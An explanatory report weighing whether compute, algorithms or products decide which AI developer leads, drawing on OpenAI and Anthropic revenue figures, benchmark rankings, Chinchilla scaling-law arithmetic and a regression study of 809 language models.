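# Do Compute and Energy Decide Which AI Developer Leads, or Do Algorithms and Products Matter More?

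## What it means to lead, and what goes into an AI model

A handful of companies build the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. To build and run these models, the companies need very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house the chips and electricity to power them. The industry calls this computing power "compute". OpenAI plans to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade, according to Quartz. Researchers, investors and the companies themselves disagree about whether such spending decides which developer leads or whether better methods and products matter more.

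In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that its larger compute gave it a structural advantage over Anthropic. It estimated its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. Yet between April and June, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). The revenue figures don't disprove OpenAI's claim, because a developer with more compute might have the better model and still earn less, or might not yet have turned its compute into anything it can sell.

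### Three meanings of leading

A developer can lead by having the best model, the most revenue or the most users.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and often combine many benchmarks into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. The index's scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to the tests, which makes it look more capable than it is.

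Which AI model ranks first depends on the month and the test. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index by three points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on that index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but called it bad at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had found the same split between the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but lost by 167 to 164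 on the software engineering part.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by a method close to Anthropic's. Adjusting for this difference narrows Anthropic's lead but doesn't remove it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Raising OpenAI's quarterly figure by the same proportion as its annual one would bring it to roughly $14 billion.

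Many news reports instead give a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure considerably. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) compares the company's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October with the roughly $68 billion a year implied by its latest quarterly accounts. Anthropic had already passed OpenAI by run rate in the month of the investor memo, with $30 billion against about $24 billion, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*.

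OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic. The ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, and Claude, though growing faster, remained much smaller, according to Dunya News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). But most ChatGPT users pay nothing. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, relayed reporting by The Information that only about 8.5% of its 1.2 billion weekly users had a paid plan. Anthropic sells more to businesses, so it can have more revenue than OpenAI with far fewer users. Ehsan counted more than 11,900 customers that paid Anthropic $100,000 or more, up from about 950 a year earlier.

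The best model doesn't necessarily earn the most money, because it is often expensive. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's Intelligence Index score at about 15% of the cost per task, and many customers will accept the cheaper model.

### What goes into a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. The arithmetic runs on thousands of chips at once, inside data centres that connect, power and cool them. A developer does not have to own this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

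Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Many experiments are small trials that show which methods are worth trying at full size. A final training run produces the model that the company releases, and inference is running that model to answer users' requests. Experiments and training together make up research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Chips used to answer users' requests are not available to researchers, so a more popular product leaves less compute for research.

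One of the three units analysts use to measure compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, which they use to count the work in a training run. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10²³, which is a one followed by 23 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a thousand of them would finish a run of 10²³ FLOP in a little over a day, but in practice it would take longer because chips seldom work at their peak.

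FLOP suit a single run but are a poor measure of a company's whole fleet of chips. Analysts measure a fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Companies more often disclose their capacity in gigawatts, the electric power that their data centres can draw. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. By Epoch's figures, one gigawatt then corresponded to a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents, up from about half a million two years earlier. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in compute.

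Compute is only one ingredient of an AI model. Another is algorithms, which include the model's design and the procedure that trains it. When the field moved from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which underlies today's chatbots, it could get much more out of the same chips. In a newsletter, Epoch AI expresses such gains in terms of compute. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the training compute, its efficiency gain is 2, and a training run of 10²³ FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge than its GPT-3, from 2020, although the two models took about the same compute to train.

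Part of that gain comes from data. Developers used to train on more or less raw web text. Now they filter it, generate synthetic text for the tasks they care about, and buy more data from specialist firms. The newsletter suggests that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

Customers buy a product rather than a bare model. The product can be a chat app, a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code, or an interface that lets a company's own software send requests to the model, with the company paying by use. Price, reliability and distribution (the channels through which a product reaches people) all matter.

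### Four views of what decides

The view that compute decides who leads goes back to a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more computation beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting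 cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while human knowledge built into a system helps at first but later holds it back.

Sutton compared methods over decades. Cheaper computation is available to every developer, so his essay does not show that the company with the most compute will beat the others in a given year. Algorithms still matter a good deal in his account, because someone has to find the methods that can use the extra compute.

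OpenAI argued in its April memo that more compute trains better models and lowers the cost of running them, the savings pay for better products, and the revenue from those products buys more compute, so an early advantage grows. A defender of this view can also argue that progress in algorithms depends on compute. Developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to new methods, and some of those methods save more in larger training runs, so the developer with the most compute gains the most from them.

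Others hold that algorithms decide, but that they spread quickly. Epoch AI's newsletter supplies the numbers for this case. Its author's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, though the true figure could well lie anywhere between twofold and fiftyfold. OpenAI's capacity in 2025 was about 1.36 times Anthropic's. At tenfold a year, a developer whose methods were seven weeks ahead would make up that difference, and at twofold a year it would need a lead of a little over five months. (This treats capacity as if all of it went into training, so it gives only a sense of scale.)

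A lead in methods may not last, however. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The newsletter's claim is only that rivals catch up soon if they can easily copy what the leader did. There is also some tension within this view, because once every developer has the same methods, compute may again be the main thing that separates them.

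A third group argues that products and distribution decide which developer leads. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by PYMNTS, attributed Anthropic's strong second quarter to the continued success of Claude Code and OpenAI's weak one to slower growth at ChatGPT. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) called going after business customers "a winning strategy". This argument is strongest when the leading models are close together and keep changing places, as they did in 2026. Customers then have little reason to follow the rankings, so they choose the tool that fits their work or the one they already have. OpenAI seemed to agree, since it narrowed its focus to coding tools and business customers and cut prices.

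It is hard, though, to separate the product from the model. A coding tool is not much use if its model writes bad code. The model can also affect how much a product costs to use. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at Pitchbook, told Axios that Anthropic's expensive Opus 4.8 could cost less per finished task than its competitors because it more often got the answer right.

The sceptical view is that these products are not useful enough for the race to matter much. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI would add only a little to productivity over the next ten years. Sceptics can point to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the group expects of an employee. The best AI agent in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant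 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. On this view, if the top-ranked model still cannot do the job, a few points on an index are not worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, $10.9 billion, was larger than its revenue.

When the test first came out, the best agent had completed only 2.5% of those freelance projects. Customers are also spending much more. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

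### What each view predicts

More than one of these views can be right, because they may be about different kinds of lead. For example, compute might determine who has the best model, while products determine who earns the most. The sceptics mainly make a claim about how much a lead is worth, whoever holds it.

Timing makes the views harder to test. Compute that a developer rents today affects its models months later and its revenue later still. Revenue also pays for more compute. As its sales grew, Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 through Google and Broadcom. If the developer with the most compute is also the most successful, that supports the compute view only if the compute came first.

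| View | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute decides | Model quality follows compute after a delay, and developers with far less compute stay behind. | A developer with much less compute holds the best model for long, or a big spender keeps producing mediocre ones. |
| Algorithms decide but spread quickly | Rivals match each new capability within months and with less compute than the pioneer used, so leads are short. | Followers fall further behind, or new methods save compute only at a scale that few can afford. |
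| Products and distribution decide | Revenue and users diverge from benchmark rankings, and customers stay when a rival's model moves ahead. | Customers move quickly to whichever model scores highest. |
| The products are only modestly useful | Careful trials find small gains in real work, and paid use levels off whichever model is ahead. | Trials find large gains, and customers go on buying more at prices that cover the cost. |

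## What scaling laws imply for a developer with more compute

OpenAI's April memo to investors had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The main theoretical support for that claim is scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. A developer can use them to estimate how much a given lead in compute would reduce error. In these formulas, more compute always helps, but each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

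### The formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called loss, is an average penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write.

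Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. Together, these two terms are the reducible error, which more compute can remove. The researchers estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

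Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. On a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best split is the point where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it lost from having less data:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The two fractions therefore stay in a fixed proportion and shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. For that to happen, N has to grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting either of these back into its fraction shows how the reducible error R falls when a developer spends its compute in the best way (K is a constant):

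R = K / C^(ab/(a+b))

With the published exponents, ab/(a+b) is about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies R by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, removing about 30% of the reducible error. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute. If all capacity went into training, OpenAI's estimated 1.36-fold lead over Anthropic in 2025 would reduce this error by less than 5%.

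Later work changed the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart and found that the published values fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, which raises the effect of tenfold compute from 30% to about 34%. They also imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the published formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with the compute budget because the two exponents are nearly equal.

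Extrapolation is a more serious problem than the exact constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that when it is fitted only to small runs, its predictions for larger ones get worse as the difference in compute grows. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thousands of times the largest budget in Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments, so the 30% is only a rough guide at the frontier.

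The same research gives an example of what a better method is worth. Earlier work had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. DeepMind accordingly gave Gopher 280 billion parameters but trained it on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, the better split between model size and data improved the model about as much as doubling the compute would have. Once they had published the method, every other developer could use it too.

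### A compute gap measured in time

Effective compute (compute times the efficiency of the methods) makes it possible to turn a compute gap into a lead in time. Suppose that two developers use the same methods and one has r times the compute of the other. If the poorer developer's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the richer one's present level after t years, when g^t = r. Taking logarithms gives:

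t = ln(r) / ln(g)

If each year compute grows fourfold and shared methods become three times as efficient, then g is 12. A tenfold gap in compute then amounts to about 11 months. OpenAI's lead of 1.9 gigawatts to 1.4 amounts to about six weeks.

Fourfold growth in compute is close to the recent trend, since Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The threefold gain from methods is much less certain because estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress differ enormously.

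Growth in compute may also slow down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see returns before they pay for each larger step, and that larger projects take longer to finish. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the current growth of training systems at 3.55-fold a year. Once funding stops rising, it expects growth of only 1.4-fold, the rate at which chips improve for the same money. Slower growth makes the same gap last longer:

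| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from shared methods | Lead from a tenfold gap | Lead from 1.9 against 1.4 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 7 months | 4 weeks |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 11 months | 6 weeks |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 15 months | 9 weeks |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 19 months | 11 weeks |
| 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 27 months | 15 weeks |
| 1.4-fold | none | nearly 7 years | 11 months |

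These figures assume that effective compute alone determines how good a model is. They also assume that both developers get each new method at the same time, spend the same share of their capacity on training, and get the same computing power from each gigawatt. Small departures from these assumptions can outweigh a small gap. For example, if Anthropic's methods were twice as efficient as OpenAI's, Anthropic would be about eight weeks ahead despite its smaller capacity. A six-week lead would also be hard to observe, because the developer with the newest model would often rank first.

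The gap can also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grew at those rates, Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts would catch up with OpenAI's 1.9 in about a year.

### When a new method narrows the gap

A new method narrows the gap in effective compute only if it helps the developer with less compute more than the one with more. If a method makes both developers five times as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. If only the developer with less compute has that method, the gap falls to twofold. If both use one that saves more in larger training runs, as some do, the gap grows.

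Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applied this condition to the ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up. One way is to invent better methods. Its researchers have to economise on compute, and they may be more willing to try a risky idea because they lose less if a run fails. But they need compute to test their ideas, and the leaders have talented researchers too. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer.

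Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can also copy from their followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Copying also takes time, because even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months for a training run. If the rival's effective compute grew twelvefold a year, it would nearly double in that time.

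Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, helps a developer that is behind more than it helps the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If that factor were five, the leader's 11-month lead would shrink to a little over three months. The leader could limit this effect by keeping its strongest models to itself, and training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up rather than overtake.

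Epoch AI concludes from this that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but admits that its evidence is thin. The evidence on distillation is especially weak because the measured savings vary greatly between benchmarks.

### Diminishing returns, scarce data and smaller models

Critics of scaling can use the same formula. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would take the need for such increases as a sign that an approach was failing. The published exponents imply that 70 times the compute removes only about half of the reducible error.

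Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that these diminishing returns will eventually narrow the gap between rich and poor developers' models. They compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. In their model, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both developers approach the same floor, E. With the exponent from an older scaling law, the difference peaks after about ten years.

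Their evidence from real models was mixed. When they compared the best model overall with the best in a fixed, low price range, the difference in test scores narrowed. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the difference seemed to stay constant or grow. A shrinking difference in loss also doesn't mean a shorter lead in time. If one developer has ten times the compute of another and both increase their compute twelvefold a year, the difference in their loss falls by about a third each year, but the one with less compute stays 11 months behind.

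A developer with more compute could run short of data sooner than one with less, because it would train larger models, which need more text. If it has no more text, the fraction B/D^b stays the same however large the model becomes. By the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have about half of Chinchilla's reducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 292 trillion. Synthetic text may ease the shortage, but making it also takes compute.

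In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) also disputes that increased scale drives improvements in performance.

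Hooker attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and good answers, distillation, step-by-step reasoning and letting a model look up documents. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from training on text. She calls the results for actual tasks "murky or inconsistent", in a passage that Dubach quotes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Some abilities improve irregularly with scale, and many of the curves are fitted to only a few models.

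Her examples show that a model's size doesn't reliably indicate its quality, but size isn't the same as compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. A distilled model also depends on the compute used to train its teacher.

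Hooker's comparisons mostly show newer models beating older ones, as one would expect if methods are improving. They don't show whether a developer with less compute can beat one with more when both use the same new methods. The asymmetry condition still applies to that question, and both developers can use most of the techniques on her list.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Hoffmann's formula covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training once took 90–99% of training compute, but later stages have become much more important. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Developers can also spend more compute on inference, by letting the finished model reason for longer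 or try a problem several times.

These methods are the main reply to the claim that scaling is running out. They give a developer new uses for its chips and don't depend on finding more human text. Hooker herself expects future progress to come partly from more compute at inference, which also requires chips.

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument that rich and poor developers will converge. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that all models learn to predict the same body of human text and so approach the same limit. They acknowledged that reinforcement learning could teach models skills beyond imitation, and that they don't know whether their result holds in that case. Distillation may not let poorer developers avoid the compute needed for reinforcement learning either, because Epoch AI argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of problems usually requires a model to learn from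 its own trial and error on a large scale.

Inference has diminishing returns of its own, at least on a single problem. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a common pattern for repeated attempts when there is a way to check the answers. The share of problems solved after k attempts, P, roughly follows

ln(P) = p × k^q

where p and q are negative constants. To take made-up values, if p is −2 and q is −0.5, the model solves 14% of problems in one attempt, 82% in 100 attempts and 98% in 10,000. The first hundredfold increase in compute helps a great deal, while the second adds only 16 percentage points. The same authors report sharply diminishing returns to inference on the length of task that a model can complete.

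A developer with more chips can also run many more tasks at once, for customers or for its own research, instead of using them all on one problem. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much this is worth, which probably varies by industry. The number of tasks a developer can run depends on more than its number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

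No established formula covers all these uses of compute together. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference each have their own dynamics. The 11 months and six weeks calculated above depend on treating effective compute as a single quantity, but the return on an extra chip may differ between these uses.

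### From lower error to capability and sales

Customers pay for working code or correct answers rather than low loss, and a given fall in loss may change these a lot or hardly at all. Fogelson and colleagues showed that whether a compute advantage appears to last can depend on how performance is measured. They assumed that the richer developer's compute keeps growing faster than the poorer one's. Even then, if performance has a ceiling, such as 100% correct answers, the poorer developer eventually catches up because both approach the ceiling.

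If performance has no ceiling, the poorer developer catches up only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. A score that rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute grows faster than that, so the richer developer's lead on it keeps growing.

One example is two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Correctness has a ceiling, so a cheaper model will eventually be nearly as good for her as the best one. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task. If a task has n independent steps and the agent fails at each with a small probability e, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/e steps. Cutting e by 30% makes that task more than 40% longer, and its length has no ceiling. Similarly,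 a cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so extra computing power no longer matters against people, but it can still matter against another program.

These results concern the long run. Even where performance has a ceiling, the gap grows before it shrinks, and the shrinking may take many years. The link between loss and performance on real tasks is also partly assumed. Fogelson and colleagues derive it for tasks made of independent steps, but in real work an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, or the agent may notice it and recover.

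Lower loss affects sales only indirectly. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a very small advantage can win the whole contract. But if customers need only a certain standard, they may choose the cheapest model that meets it. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run, even when a larger one would have a lower loss for the same training compute.

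Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure of AI capability and ask for more research on how it grows with investment in compute. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to justify the spending. If it stopped doing so, the richest developers could no longer increase their compute so quickly, and their lead in compute might shrink.

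## Statistical studies of what separates better models from worse ones

Hoffmann's team trained its own models, so it could vary size and data while keeping the rest of the method the same. Commercial models differ in compute, age and developer at once. To separate these influences, researchers collect the scores of many finished models and fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor adds to a score when the others stay the same.

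### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token. Their formula is:

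ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the adjusted score and C is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which suits a test whose scores can't exceed 100%. The period effect is how much better models from a later period score with the same compute, and it represents progress in methods that the whole field shares. The developer effect is how much better or worse a developer's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. It represents developer-specific efficiency, the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

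With a slope of 0.789, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That raises a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 90% to 95%.

Any effect in the formula adds to the log-odds just as extra compute does. It therefore has an equivalent compute factor M, the multiple of compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Setting 0.789 × log₁₀(M) equal to the effect gives:

M = 10^(effect/0.789)

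The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, so a developer in the first period would have needed 10^0.877, or about 7.5, times the compute to get the same score. The effect for the middle period is slightly higher, at 0.702, so on these estimates all the shared progress came before the middle of 2024, though the margins of error are wide enough that there could have been some later gain.

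The same calculation gives a compute factor for each developer. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals worked out from the study's standard errors, with no allowance for uncertainty in the slope.

| Developer | Effect | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 4.8 | 1 to 23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
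| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 62 | 41 to 92 |

The highest factors, up to 61 according to Mertens and colleagues, compare Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers, not with other leading companies. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are almost useless. The data are consistent with OpenAI being anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient, and they can't show which of the three companies has the best methods.

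Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of the major developers' models was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile. Some of that spread may come from experiments, specialisation or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). But the spread also includes errors in the compute estimates, so not all of it reflects differences in method.

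### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

To find out what moved the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Estimated compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000-fold. The regression coefficients split the rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Calculation | Change in log-odds |
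|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.789 × (27.6 − 23.9) | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | 0.692 − 0 | +0.7 |
| Developer | 0.805 (OpenAI) − 0.535 (Meta) | +0.3 |
| Model | remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, which leaves an oddly large negative remainder. By the compute-factor formula, this means that GPT-4.5's efficiency relative to OpenAI's usual level was about 50 times lower than Llama 2 70B's relative to Meta's. Either GPT-4.5 was remarkably inefficient or the estimate of its compute is too high.

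The second explanation is quite plausible, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 models, including the large closed ones, the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. A commenter on Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, estimated that GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a twentieth of the study's figure. This is also a guess, but using it would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.9 and nearly remove the odd remainder.

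The result also depends on the slope, which was only 0.467 among the 61 larger models from major developers. Using that group's coefficients, compute contributes 1.7, shared methods 0.8 and the change of developer 0.7. Compute is still the largest contributor but is no longer enough by itself. Errors in the guessed compute could have flattened this slope, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

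Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek V3, with 73.2%, and compute contributed 1.5. The published table for this comparison contains a mistake, since its four parts add up to 1.2 but the printed total is 2.5. The two scores imply a rise of 1.8, so compute would account for about four fifths of it.

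Even this check depends on how one counts compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion in use for any one token. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the six-FLOP rule applied to all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for a later version, according to a comment on Scher's post. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute contributes only about 0.5 of the 1.8. Correcting every model of this design would also change the slope, so 0.5 is not a new estimate. But the lower count means that the check supports the claim about compute much less than it seems to, and that DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is probably too low.

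### Two percentages for the importance of compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They also find, using a different measure, that compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores between models. The researchers calculated each factor's share from how much it improved the regression's fit, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Many models in the sample used similar amounts of compute and still scored very differently, so compute can't explain those differences. Shared progress explained 3–10% of the variation, depending on the sample, and differences between developers explained 14–34%. Across all the models, 47% remained unexplained. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rose to 45%.

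The 80–90% figure is about the level that a single top model reached. The researchers added up the parts of the model's log-odds and calculated compute's share of the sum, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. This share depends on the starting point chosen for compute. The coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards. Starting at 10²² FLOP would lower the share to about 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5.

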